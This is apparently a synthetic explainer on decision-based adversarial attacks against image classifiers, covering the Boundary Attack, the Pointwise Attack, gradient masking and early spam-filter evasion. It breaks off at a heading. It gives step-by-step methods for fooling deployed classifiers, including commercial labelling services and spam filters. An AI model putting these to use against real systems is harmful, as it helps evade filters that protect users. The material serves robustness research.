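# Decision-based adversarial attacks: the Boundary Attack, the Pointwise Attack and defences that hide gradients

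## Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it a wrong label. The alteration, called a perturbation, is often too small for a person to notice. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a neural network that names the main object in a photograph. It may correctly label a picture as a tiger cat, then label it a bus after a slight change to the pixel values. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports making the image network Inception v3 err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

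An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such a perturbation. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label chosen in advance. In a decision-based attack, also called a hard-label or label-only attack, the attacker submits inputs and sees only the labels that come back, not the model's parameters or its confidence. Outsiders who use a company's classifier over the internet are often in roughly this position. Researchers also use these attacks because they can expose weaknesses in a defended model that other attacks miss.

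### Four kinds of attack

Brendel and colleagues sort attacks by the information they use, and note that most kinds are easy to obstruct.

A gradient-based attack needs access to the whole model. The attacker computes the derivative of the model's loss, which measures how wrong its output is, with respect to each input pixel. Together these derivatives form the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss. A defender can hinder the attack by adding a non-differentiable component to the model.

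In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's class probabilities or similar scores. The attacker can estimate the gradient numerically by changing the input slightly and recording how the scores change. Randomness inside the model makes this estimate unreliable.

In a transfer-based attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to create adversarial examples, and sends them to the real target. This works because adversarial examples for one model often fool another. It is less effective when the defender has trained the target on adversarial examples from several substitute models, a method that withstood nearly all the attacks in a 2017 Kaggle competition.

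A decision-based attack uses the target's final label alone. Each input sent, with the label received in return, counts as one query.

Papers differ on whether transfer attacks count as decision-based. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, count them, since an attacker can train a substitute model on labels obtained from the target. Brendel and colleagues treat the two as separate, because a substitute usually requires knowledge of the training data. The narrower definition is more useful here, so in what follows a decision-based attack is one that queries the target directly and builds no substitute. "White-box" commonly refers to the setting in which the attacker has the whole model, and "black-box" to settings in which the attacker sees only its outputs, whether scores or labels.

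### The problem in symbols

Chen and colleagues supply a compact notation. Let x* be the original input, a list of numbers such as pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let x′ be an altered version of it. The classifier computes a probability for every class and returns the class with the highest one. For an untargeted attack, the margin function S is

S(x′) = (highest probability of any other class at x′) − (probability of the original class at x′),

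where the original class is the label the model gives to x*. For a targeted attack, S is the probability of the chosen class minus the highest probability among the rest. In both cases x′ is adversarial exactly when S(x′) > 0, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where S = 0.

The label function φ(x′) = sign(S(x′)) equals 1 when S is positive and −1 otherwise, including on the boundary itself. An attacker who sees only labels can compute φ but not S. The task is then to

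minimise the distance d(x′, x*) subject to φ(x′) = 1.

Suppose a model gives a photograph the probabilities 0.50 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.20 for car, so that S = −0.20. A perturbation changes them to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and S rises to −0.05. An attacker who sees the scores learns that the change helped, while one who sees only the label gets "cat" both times and learns almost nothing. The value of φ flips from −1 to 1 only when a further change raises dog above cat. Because labels are informative where they change, decision-based attacks search mostly near the boundary. To get there, the attacker needs at least one adversarial input to start from, however far it lies from x*.

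### Measuring a perturbation

The distance d can be any of several norms, and the choice affects which attack looks strong. For a perturbation v with coordinates vᵢ, Carlini and Wagner give the formula ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 is the L1 norm and p = 2 is the L2 norm. The L0 and L∞ norms are defined separately.

If a four-pixel greyscale image changes from (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the perturbation is (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0).

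| Norm | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of changed coordinates | 2 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.4 |

Changing all four pixels by 0.2 instead would give an L0 norm of 4, an L1 norm of 0.8, an L2 norm of 0.4 and an L∞ norm of 0.2. That perturbation is larger than the one in the table by two of the measures and smaller by the other two. In colour images, each pixel has three values, so L0 can be counted in different ways. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its colours change, while in some other attacks, each colour is counted separately. Carlini and Wagner also caution that no such norm perfectly measures what looks similar to a person.

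### Two standard gradient-based attacks

Most comparisons with decision-based attacks use one of two gradient-based methods, which Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) rated the most effective of their kind in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed as the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fixes a budget ε and searches within it for the input with the highest loss. The attack moves every coordinate by a small step α in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient, then projects the result back into the allowed region around x*. In symbols, x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y))], where L is the loss, y the correct label and Π the projection. The attacker repeats this many times, and often restarts from several random points inside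 the region. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, with no fixed budget. Its L2 form minimises ‖x′ − x*‖² + c · max(−S(x′), 0), where S is computed from the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. The first term keeps x′ near the original, the second falls to zero once x′ is adversarial, and the constant c sets the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner found it best to use the smallest c that still produces an adversarial example. When comparing versions of the method, they looked for this value with 20 rounds of binary search, each running 10,000 gradient steps.

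### Gradient masking and the meaning of a failed attack

Both methods need a useful gradient. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the name gradient masking for defences that leave a model without one. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training examples. It has no gradient to follow, yet small perturbations can still fool it. According to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), masking can also mean that the gradient is too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, and the defender may not have intended this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" only when the design of the defence necessarily causes the masking. In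 all these cases the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who sees only labels can often find them, for reasons covered in a later section.

Masking is a serious problem for evaluation because an attack can only give an upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5 from x*, the smallest perturbation is at most 0.5, but it could be 0.1. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. An attack that finds nothing within its budget gives no bound, since there may be nothing to find or the search may have been poor. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

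The record of broken defences suggests that attacks often search poorly for adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probability outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks later succeeded on 100% of images. A more recent example is "Ensemble everything everywhere", which combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy resolutions of the same image. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested it with AutoAttack, a widely used suite of automated attacks, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the model still classified 61.8% of images correctly. They then attacked a copy of the model that combined layers with a plain average, transferred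 the results to the real model, and averaged gradients over many random draws. These changes and a few further refinements reduced accuracy to about 11%. The sample was only 100 images, but a gap of 50 percentage points is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

Successful attacks also need checking. An earlier version of the same evaluation contained a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size, and the team had to correct its results. They recommend saving the adversarial examples and verifying them with a separate program; any example that passes is solid evidence, whatever method produced it.

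A gradient-based attack can fail because the defence masks its gradients, even if the model is not robust, and some warning signs suggest this has happened. Athalye and colleagues point out that any attack should reach 100% success when the perturbation is unlimited, and that random sampling should not find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. An attacker who sees only the model's outputs should also not beat one who has the whole model. If that happens, masking is a likely explanation, which is one reason to run a decision-based attack even when the model's gradients are available. These signs are not exhaustive, so a defence that shows none of them may still mask its gradients.

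### Two ways of reporting results

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack limited to a stated perturbation size. Median adversarial distance, which needs no such limit, is the median size of the smallest adversarial perturbation the attack found for each test input. At that size, the attack has fooled the model on half of the inputs.

Suppose an attack on five correctly classified images finds adversarial examples at L2 distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The median distance is 0.4, and robust accuracy is 60% at a threshold of 0.3 and 20% at a threshold of 0.6. An improved attack that shortened the longest distance from 0.9 to 0.7 would not change any of these three figures, so a real difference between attacks may not show up in either measure. Both measures are also upper bounds, because a better attack on the same images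 could lower them but not raise them.

Robust accuracy suits PGD because PGD works within a fixed budget. The median perturbation size suits attacks that shrink a perturbation step by step, as the Carlini-Wagner attack and most decision-based attacks do. Papers differ in their units. Brendel and colleagues report the median of the squared L2 norm divided by the number of coordinates, which produces very small numbers, such as 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so this corresponds to an L2 distance of about 0.15 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

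For a decision-based attack, either measure means little without a query count, because the distance usually keeps falling as the attacker sends more queries. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer therefore plot the mean distance against the number of queries, and report the share of images on which an attack gets below a given distance within a given number of queries. The mean and median distance are not interchangeable, because a few very resistant images can raise the mean while barely changing the median.

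### Attacks from labels before 2017

Digital watermarking researchers were finding boundaries through yes-or-no answers before the study of adversarial examples in neural networks began. In watermarking, the owner of an image hides a faint pattern in it, and a detector reports whether the pattern is present. In an oracle attack, someone with access to the detector keeps modifying a marked image until the detector no longer finds the mark, while trying to preserve the picture. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, used one notation to express both this attack and the evasion of a classifier as the same optimisation problem, which is to find the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. They found that the two research communities had developed similar methods in parallel without noticing. Maho and colleagues trace the watermarking work back to 1997 and argue that it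 already contained the main components of current decision-based attacks, including a binary search for the boundary and an estimate of the gradient there. In their view, HopSkipJumpAttack closely resembles a watermarking attack from 2006.

Lowd and Meek (2005) treated attacks on spam filters more formally in *Adversarial Learning*. They considered a spammer who has an ideal message, can test any variant against the filter, and wants to get through with as few changes as possible. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. Lowd and Meek proved that a modest number of queries (polynomial in the size of the problem) is enough for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. With continuous features, the attacker changes the blocked message into the passed one feature by feature until the label flips,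 which identifies a feature that matters. Searches along each of the other features then reveal their relative weights, and the attacker alters the feature with the most weight relative to how much changing it spoils the message. The result can be as close as the attacker likes to the least spoiled message that gets through.

Features that are either present or absent, such as words, are harder. Even deciding whether a given word can affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Lowd and Meek still found a procedure that gets spam past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts with a message that the filter passes and undoes its differences from the ideal spam one at a time, keeping each reversal if the filter still passes the message. It also tries to replace two differences with one new one. The Pointwise Attack, introduced over a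 decade later, undoes changes in a similar way.

They tested an optimised version on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a vocabulary of 23,000 English words, the attacker needed a median of 261,000 queries against one type of filter and 119,000 against the other. Restricting the vocabulary to 1,000 words reduced the medians to between 9,000 and 25,000. The median disguise was within 17% of the smallest possible change to the message. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered (16.3% of runs on one filter and 27.6% on the other). *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) later extended the theory to classifiers in which one of the two classes forms a convex region. Deep neural networks are not guaranteed to form such a region.

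Papernot and colleagues got around the difficulty by training a substitute model. Their attacker collects a few inputs, obtains the target's labels for them, and trains a local network on the labelled inputs. The attacker then shifts each input a small step in the direction that most affects the local network's output, obtains labels for the new points, and trains again. Every round doubles the data. Finally, the attacker computes adversarial examples on the local network with a single gradient step and sends them to the target. Against a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, an attack that started from 150 images of a standard test set fooled the target on 84.24% of attempts. Another attack started from 100 digits handwritten by the researchers, grew to 6,400 labelled images, and succeeded on 78.72% of attempts. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and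 88.94% of the adversarial examples after only 800 queries each.

All three services classified handwritten digits, and the perturbations could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large change. Brendel and colleagues observed that the method suits data in which members of a class look similar, and that nobody had shown it to work on varied natural photographs. The simplest direct alternative, a search along a random line away from the original image, produced perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks. The Boundary Attack was designed in 2017 to fill this gap.

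## How the Boundary Attack works

The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel and colleagues, starts from an input that already has an adversarial label, usually a long way from the original, and moves it towards the original in small random steps. Nearly every earlier attack on neural networks worked in the opposite direction, starting at the original image and moving outwards until the label changed. After each proposed step, the attacker sends the new input to the model, keeps the step if the label is still adversarial, and otherwise discards it and tries another. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. Every accepted step ends closer to the original and keeps the adversarial label, so the attacker can stop at any time with a valid adversarial example.

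Once the walk reaches the decision boundary, it mostly moves sideways along the boundary, with small steps towards the original. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) picture the adversarial region as a cone. The attack uses sideways steps to search for a direction that leads deeper into the cone, which makes room for the next step towards the original.

### Where the walk starts

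An untargeted attack can usually start from random noise. Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value uniformly from the allowed range, 0 to 255, and draw again if the noise does not meet the attacker's condition. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, uniform noise typically lies at an L2 distance of 16 or more from a CIFAR-10 image, and the finished perturbations were typically less than a hundredth of that size. Foolbox, a software library that contains the reference implementation of the attack, starts closer by default, blending the original with a noise image until the model misclassifies the blend.

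A targeted attack starts from an image that the model already assigns to the target class. In one run, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a dalmatian and moved it towards a photograph of a tiger cat. The model classifies the dalmatian photograph correctly, so at this stage the image is "adversarial" only in the sense that its label meets the attacker's condition. The model misclassifies the image later, when a person would call it a cat and the model still labels it "dalmatian".

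The attacker can save many steps by moving straight to the boundary before the random walk begins. Brunner and colleagues choose the image of the target class that is closest to the original, then run a binary search along the line between the two. They test the midpoint, keep the half with one adversarial and one non-adversarial end, and repeat. This usually took fewer than ten queries, since ten halvings locate the crossing point to within about a thousandth of the starting distance.

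Starting closer to the original should also give a better result for the same number of queries. Shi, Han and Tian (2020), in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, derive this from a simplified model in which the chance of misclassification rises steadily with distance from the original. They therefore start from adversarial examples computed on a substitute model, which makes the method a hybrid of transfer-based and decision-based attacks. Their result is about the average case, so a close start can still lead to a poor place on the boundary.

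### One step of the walk

Let x* be the original, xₖ the current adversarial input and D the L2 distance between them. Brendel and colleagues want a random perturbation η that satisfies three constraints:

1. Every coordinate of xₖ + η stays in the valid pixel range.
2. The perturbation has relative length δ, so that ‖η‖ = δD.
3. The perturbation brings the input closer to the original by a relative amount ε, so that D − ‖xₖ + η − x*‖ = εD.

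The choice should be as random as possible within these constraints, because the attacker has no reason yet to prefer any direction. Sampling exactly from the resulting distribution is difficult, so the attack approximates it.

It first draws an independent number from a standard normal distribution for every coordinate, rescales the whole vector to length δD, and adds it to xₖ. A Gaussian draw of this kind favours no direction. Next, it projects the result back onto the sphere around the original on which xₖ lies:

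z = x* + D · (xₖ + η − x*) / ‖xₖ + η − x*‖.

The point z is exactly as far from the original as xₖ was, so the attack has only moved sideways. Finally, it takes a small step towards the original, to z − ε(z − x*). The attack clips values that leave the valid range, which changes the lengths slightly, but for small steps in high dimensions the second constraint still holds approximately.

Suppose D = 10, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. The random draw then has length 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the line back to the original, so the draw moves the input to a distance of about √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05 from the original. The projection returns it to 10, and the inward step takes it to 9.9. If the model still gives an adversarial label there, the new point becomes xₖ₊₁.

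Implementations differ in how many candidates they try before moving. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that draws a batch of candidates, applies all three operations to each, and keeps the adversarial one closest to the original. If none is adversarial, it draws another batch. Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, a manual page for an older release, gives a limit of 25 trial directions in each of 5,000 iterations, so one iteration can use several queries.

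### Why half of the sideways steps should succeed

The attack has only two important settings, δ and ε, and it adjusts both as it runs. Brendel and colleagues test the sideways point z before they add the inward step. They reduce δ if far fewer than half of these points are adversarial, and increase it if the share is close to half or higher.

A smooth boundary looks flat up close, so a short random step from a point on it is about equally likely to land in the adversarial region or in the original class. A success rate near 50% therefore suggests that the steps are short enough to treat the boundary as flat. A much lower rate means that the steps are long enough for curvature to matter. The rate can exceed 50% when the current point lies some way inside the adversarial region, and the attack can then take longer steps. The method is based on trust-region methods in numerical optimisation,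 which use a simple approximation within a certain radius and adjust the radius according to how well the approximation works.

The attack adjusts the inward step size, ε, by a similar rule, lowering it when too few inward steps succeed and raising it when too many do. Brendel and colleagues give no target success rate for this step, but Wiyatno and colleagues suggest about half here too.

### A worked example

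An example with a flat boundary shows how strongly the success rate depends on δ. The inputs have dimension d = 3,072, as CIFAR-10 images do. The original is at the origin, and an input is adversarial when its first coordinate is greater than 6, so the boundary is at distance 6 from the original. The current point is (6, 8, 0, …, 0), which lies on the boundary at distance 10 from the original. The boundary point closest to the original is (6, 0, 0, …, 0), so the walk could still reduce the distance by 40%.

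A sideways step has length 10δ and a random direction perpendicular to the line from the original to the current point. The perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6, 0, …, 0) increases the first coordinate most. A random perpendicular direction has a component of about g/√d along this one, where g is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The step therefore changes the first coordinate by about 10δ × 0.8 × g/√d = 8δg/√d.

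The projection onto the sphere then takes something away. Before the projection, the distance from the original has grown from 10 to 10√(1 + δ²). Shrinking it back multiplies every coordinate by about 1 − δ²/2, which lowers the first coordinate by about 6 × δ²/2 = 3δ². The margin, meaning here how far the new point lies beyond the boundary, is therefore about

8δg/√d − 3δ².

The step succeeds when this is positive, which means g > 3δ√d/8. With δ = 0.1, g must exceed 2.08, which happens about 2% of the time. With δ = 0.01, it must exceed only 0.21, which happens about 42% of the time. The boundary is flat in this example, so the shortfall from 50% comes entirely from the sphere's curvature. In practice the boundary can also be curved, and the 50% rule responds to the combined effect of both curvatures.

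The same formula gives the success rate in other situations. The second row below uses the dimension of the 299 by 299 pixel colour photographs in Brunner and colleagues' experiments. In the third row, the walk is nearly finished and the current point lies on the boundary at distance 6.1, so the 8 in the formula becomes √(6.1² − 6²) = 1.1.

| Situation | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
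| 3,072 coordinates, distance 10 | 2% | 42% | 49% |
| 268,203 coordinates, distance 10 | almost 0% | 3% | 42% |
| 3,072 coordinates, distance 6.1 | almost 0% | 7% | 44% |

To keep the same success rate as the dimension d grows, the step size δ must shrink in proportion to 1/√d. Progress slows even more, because δ also multiplies the term g/√d. The margin therefore falls in proportion to 1/d, so on this flat boundary an image with 87 times as many coordinates needs roughly 87 times as many steps. Steps must also shrink as the walk approaches the closest point, even when the dimension stays the same.

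The margin limits how far the attack can then move inwards. An inward step of relative size ε lowers the first coordinate by about 6ε. With δ = 0.01 and a fairly lucky draw of g = 1, the margin is about 0.0011, so ε can be at most about 0.0002. A step of that size moves the input from distance 10 to about 9.998. Because the steps are so small, the attack needs many queries even on the simplest possible boundary.

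An attacker with access to the gradient could calculate the best sideways direction directly. In the example, a step with δ = 0.1 along (0.8, −0.6, 0, …, 0) produces a margin of 0.77, while the same step in a random direction usually fails. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), by the three inventors of the Boundary Attack and two colleagues, presents a gradient-based attack that also starts from a distant adversarial input and follows the boundary inwards. It estimates the local boundary from the gradient and solves a small optimisation problem to find the best step within a given radius.

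### Step sizes in practice and when to stop

In the current Foolbox version, δ and ε both start at 0.01, and each adjustment multiplies or divides them by 1.5. The example suggests that this starting ε is far too large for a point on the boundary, since an inward step of 0.01 would need a margin of 0.06. The attack can take steps this large while crossing the interior of the adversarial region, but must shrink them sharply once it reaches the boundary.

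The attack has converged when ε approaches zero. At the closest point of the flat boundary, (6, 0, 0, …, 0), the random term in the margin disappears and only −3δ² remains, so every sideways step fails and no inward step is possible. By default, Foolbox stops when ε falls below 10⁻⁷ or after 25,000 steps. The step limit can end a run well before convergence, which took more than a million queries on average in one of Brendel and colleagues' tests on large photographs. A researcher who keeps the default limit may therefore report a larger perturbation than the attack could have reached.

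Adaptive step sizes can also hurt the attack when queries are scarce, because it must estimate its success rates from few trials. Brunner and colleagues found these estimates very noisy in runs of fewer than 15,000 queries, and concluded that the original adjustment scheme made the attack worse. They instead started with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.002, reduced both after each failure, and restored the starting values after a success or after 50 failures in a row. This worked well early on, but beyond about 10,000 queries it wasted samples because the attack kept returning to steps that were by then too long.

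Shi and colleagues instead multiply both step sizes by a constant factor below 1 after every success. They point out that with fixed step lengths, queries succeed less often as the perturbation shrinks. The original attack partly avoids this problem by defining δ and ε relative to the current distance D, so the absolute steps shrink with D. Near the end of the walk, the relative steps have to shrink too (see the last row of the table).

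### What the attacker can ask for

Apart from the starting input, the attack needs only a yes-or-no answer on whether an input is adversarial. The attacker can define "adversarial" freely without changing the rest of the algorithm. Besides untargeted and targeted misclassification, Brendel and colleagues list top-k misclassification, in which the original class must not be among the model's k highest-ranked classes. For speech recognition, the condition could be a minimum word-error rate, which measures how much of a transcript is wrong.

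None of these conditions has to be differentiable. A gradient-based attack needs a smooth loss function that stands in for the attacker's goal, and a good one can be hard to find for something like a word-error rate. The Boundary Attack can test the goal directly. But some conditions require more than the final label. Brendel and colleagues mention thresholds on confidence scores, which an attacker can check only if the service reveals the scores. The algorithm would run unchanged with such a condition, but the attack would no longer be strictly decision-based.

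Brunner and colleagues used this freedom against a commercial image-labelling service whose full list of classes they did not know. To get an image of a person labelled as a bear, they accepted any image whose top label contained the word "bear", so "grizzly bear" and "brown bear" also counted. They also required that "face", "facial expression", "skin" and "person" be absent from the output. In another test, an image counted as adversarial when the service returned neither "pedestrian" nor related labels such as "walking" and "clothes". A group of labels gives the attack a larger region to move in than any single label, and prevents it from getting stuck when a near-synonym becomes the top label.

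The attack also works on inputs other than images. *DTP-Attack* (2026) applies nearly the same walk to models that predict the paths of moving objects. It perturbs a recorded trajectory and receives only a yes-or-no answer on whether the prediction has failed in the desired way. It adjusts δ so that about half of the sideways steps remain adversarial.

Brendel and colleagues consider it trivial in most cases to find a starting input that meets the condition, but it is harder in a targeted attack when the attacker has no example of the target class.

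### Why the attack finds only local minima

On a flat boundary, the walk can end at only one point. A neural network's boundary is curved, and it may have several points that are closer to the original than the rest of the boundary around them. At each of these local minima, every short sideways step lands in the original class. The success rate falls sharply, the steps shrink, and the attack stops, even if a much closer adversarial input exists elsewhere. The attack cannot move away from the minimum because it accepts only moves that reduce the distance. A long jump could in principle reach a better region, but long random steps rarely succeed in high dimensions, as the worked example shows.

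Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on the same image and compared the resulting perturbations. The runs ended in essentially two different minima at similar distances from the original. They took this as evidence that the attack is very stable against the choice of starting point. For this image, the size of the perturbation was stable, but its pattern varied. However, ten runs on one image are weak evidence about other images, and all ten could have missed a closer minimum.

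Later tests of targeted attacks found that results depended much more on the starting point. *RamBoAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2021) first used a toy problem with two coordinates and a wavy boundary, z₂ = (z₁ − 2)(z₁ − 1)²(z₁ + 1)³. The Boundary Attack was run 100,000 times from one starting point with different random seeds, and it never found the closest adversarial point. HopSkipJumpAttack, a later method that estimates the direction of the boundary, found it in 2.5% of runs. From a different starting point, both attacks could reach it. The toy problem shows that a bad start can trap the walk despite its randomness, but it may exaggerate how often this happens. With two coordinates the walk can move sideways in only two directions, whereas in an image it has thousands of ways around an obstacle.

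Vo and colleagues also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10. They called a pair of images a hard case if an attack that started from one could not get within an L2 distance of 0.9 of the other in 50,000 queries. Among 100 randomly chosen hard cases for each attack, the final distance depended strongly on which of ten starting images the attacker used. In one example, with a car as the original and "dog" as the target label, the Boundary Attack did better from one photograph of a dog, while HopSkipJumpAttack did better from another. Vo and colleagues knew of no way to identify a good starting image in advance. The stability in Brendel and colleagues' ten runs therefore does not extend to every targeted attack, although these results do not show how common the problem is, because the cases were selected for their difficulty.

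The attack is also not guaranteed to converge. Li and colleagues make this criticism of random walks in general, and contrast them with later attacks that treat the search as a standard optimisation problem. A very small ε means that recent inward steps have failed, as expected at a local minimum, but it does not prove that the attack has reached one.

An attacker with queries to spare can start several runs from different inputs and keep the smallest perturbation, since each run produces a valid adversarial example. Ten starts use about ten times as many queries as one. Vo and colleagues propose a different remedy for runs that have stalled. Their attack changes a few square blocks of pixels at a time, moving the values in each block towards those of the original, and keeps the change if the label remains adversarial. It then returns to a more conventional search. On the toy boundary, where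 the equivalent move changes one coordinate at a time, this combination reached the closest point or came very near it in all 100,000 runs.

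## How the Pointwise Attack works

The Pointwise Attack is designed to change as few pixels as possible, which means minimising the L0 norm of the perturbation. The Boundary Attack, by contrast, shrinks the perturbation as a whole and usually leaves almost every pixel slightly changed. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Pointwise Attack for tests on MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The team included all three inventors of the Boundary Attack. Both methods start from an input that is already adversarial and work back towards the original.

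The attack has three steps:

1. Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and increase the amount until the label changes.
2. Visit the changed pixels one by one. Set each back to its original value and query the model. If the input is still adversarial, keep the restoration; otherwise undo it.
3. Make further passes over the pixels that are still changed, and stop when a full pass restores none of them.

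The attack may need more than one pass because a network's response to one pixel depends on the others. A pixel that the attack could not restore to its original value in the first pass may become restorable after other pixels are restored.

A targeted attack usually starts from an image of the target class, as in the Boundary Attack, and Foolbox lets the attacker supply one.

### Moving pixels part of the way back

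Schott and colleagues describe only full restorations, but published code also restores values partway. According to its documentation, Foolbox runs a binary search between the adversarial and original values of each coordinate. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pointwise_attack*, which Huawei wrote in 2019, has two stages. The first restores coordinates completely, as above. The second retries each remaining coordinate and, if full restoration fails, uses ten binary search steps to find how far the value can move towards the original before the label flips back.

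This second stage shrinks the changes but rarely reduces their number, because a coordinate that has moved 90% of the way back to its original value still counts as changed under the L0 norm. The stage does reduce the L1 and L2 norms of the changes, and researchers also use the attack for those norms.

### What the stopping rule guarantees

When the attack stops by its own rule, no single changed pixel can return to its original value without the image losing its adversarial label. This holds for any model that always gives the same input the same label, whatever the shape of its decision boundary.

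The rule does not guarantee the fewest possible changed pixels. The attack never tests restoring two pixels at once, which may leave the image adversarial even when restoring either one alone would not. It also never changes a pixel again after restoring it, and never changes pixels that the initial noise left untouched. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

Implementations can also stop before the guarantee applies. MindSpore's first stage runs for at most 1,000 rounds by default and restores at most one coordinate per round. It also stops once the perturbation is small enough in the L2 norm.

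### Why the order matters

The attack can miss the minimum. For example, suppose the noise has changed five pixels with weights 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 10, and the input is adversarial as long as the weights of the changed pixels sum to at least 4.

If the attack visits heavy pixels first, it restores the pixel of weight 4, leaving a sum of 6, and then one of weight 2, leaving 4. Restoring any other pixel would bring the sum below 4, so the attack stops with three changed pixels, of weights 2, 1 and 1. If it visits light pixels first, it restores both pixels of weight 1 and both of weight 2. It then stops with one changed pixel, of weight 4.

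Both results satisfy the stopping rule. With a random order, the attack ends in one of three ways:

| Pixels still changed | Their weights | Share of random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 57% |
| 2 | 2 and 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 2, 1 and 1 | 20% |

The best result is also the most common because the attack can restore the heavy pixel only near the beginning, while the sum is still high. If it restores lighter pixels first, the sum drops too low for it to restore the heavy pixel, which stays changed.

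A bad order can have a much worse result than in this example. If one pixel has weight 99, the other 99 pixels each have weight 1, and the threshold is 99, the attack ends with 99 changed pixels if it visits the heavy pixel first and one changed pixel otherwise. A random order has a 1% chance of putting the heavy pixel first.

Lowd and Meek's procedure for spam filters can escape such dead ends because it also replaces two changes with one new change. In the five-pixel example, it could replace the two pixels of weight 1 with the restored pixel of weight 2, then replace both pixels of weight 2 with the pixel of weight 4. The Pointwise Attack doesn't make such replacements, so it has no bound like theirs, which limits the number of changes to twice the minimum.

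As with the Boundary Attack, the attacker can run the Pointwise Attack several times and keep the best result. In the five-pixel example, a single run misses the minimum 43% of the time, the best of three runs misses it 8% of the time, and the best of ten misses it about once in 4,300 attempts. On a real image, each restart can also draw new noise, which gives the attack a different set of pixels to choose from.

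Schott and colleagues list their results under "Pointwise Attack 10x", which probably means ten runs per image. On an ordinary MNIST network with no defence, salt-and-pepper noise alone had to alter a median of 44 pixels to change the label, and the Pointwise Attack reduced this to 9. With at most 12 pixels altered, the network's accuracy was 91% against the noise and 19% against the attack.

### What a run costs

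Each pass needs one query for every coordinate that is still changed. If m coordinates are changed at the start, the first pass takes m queries. In the worst case every pass restores only one coordinate, so the total is m + (m − 1) + … + 1 = m(m + 1)/2.

| | MNIST digit | 224 by 224 colour photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 784 | 50,176 |
| Coordinates | 784 | 150,528 |
| Queries for one pass, all coordinates changed | 784 | 150,528 |
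| Queries in the worst case | 307,720 | about 11.3 billion |

An untargeted attack on MNIST takes far fewer queries than expected from the table, because the noise changes few pixels. If it changes 44 pixels, the first pass takes 44 queries. If 9 pixels are still changed after that pass and none of them can be restored, a second pass of 9 queries confirms this. Finding the starting point can take more queries. By default, an older version of Foolbox tries up to 100 noise levels and repeats the search ten times.

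A targeted attack on a photograph needs especially many queries. It starts from a different photograph, so nearly all 150,528 coordinates differ from the original. With 20,000 queries, an attacker can restore at most about 13% of them.

MindSpore shuffles the coordinates and starts a new round after every successful restoration. This adds to the number of queries, because it may test the same unrestorable coordinates many times.

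### SparseEvo

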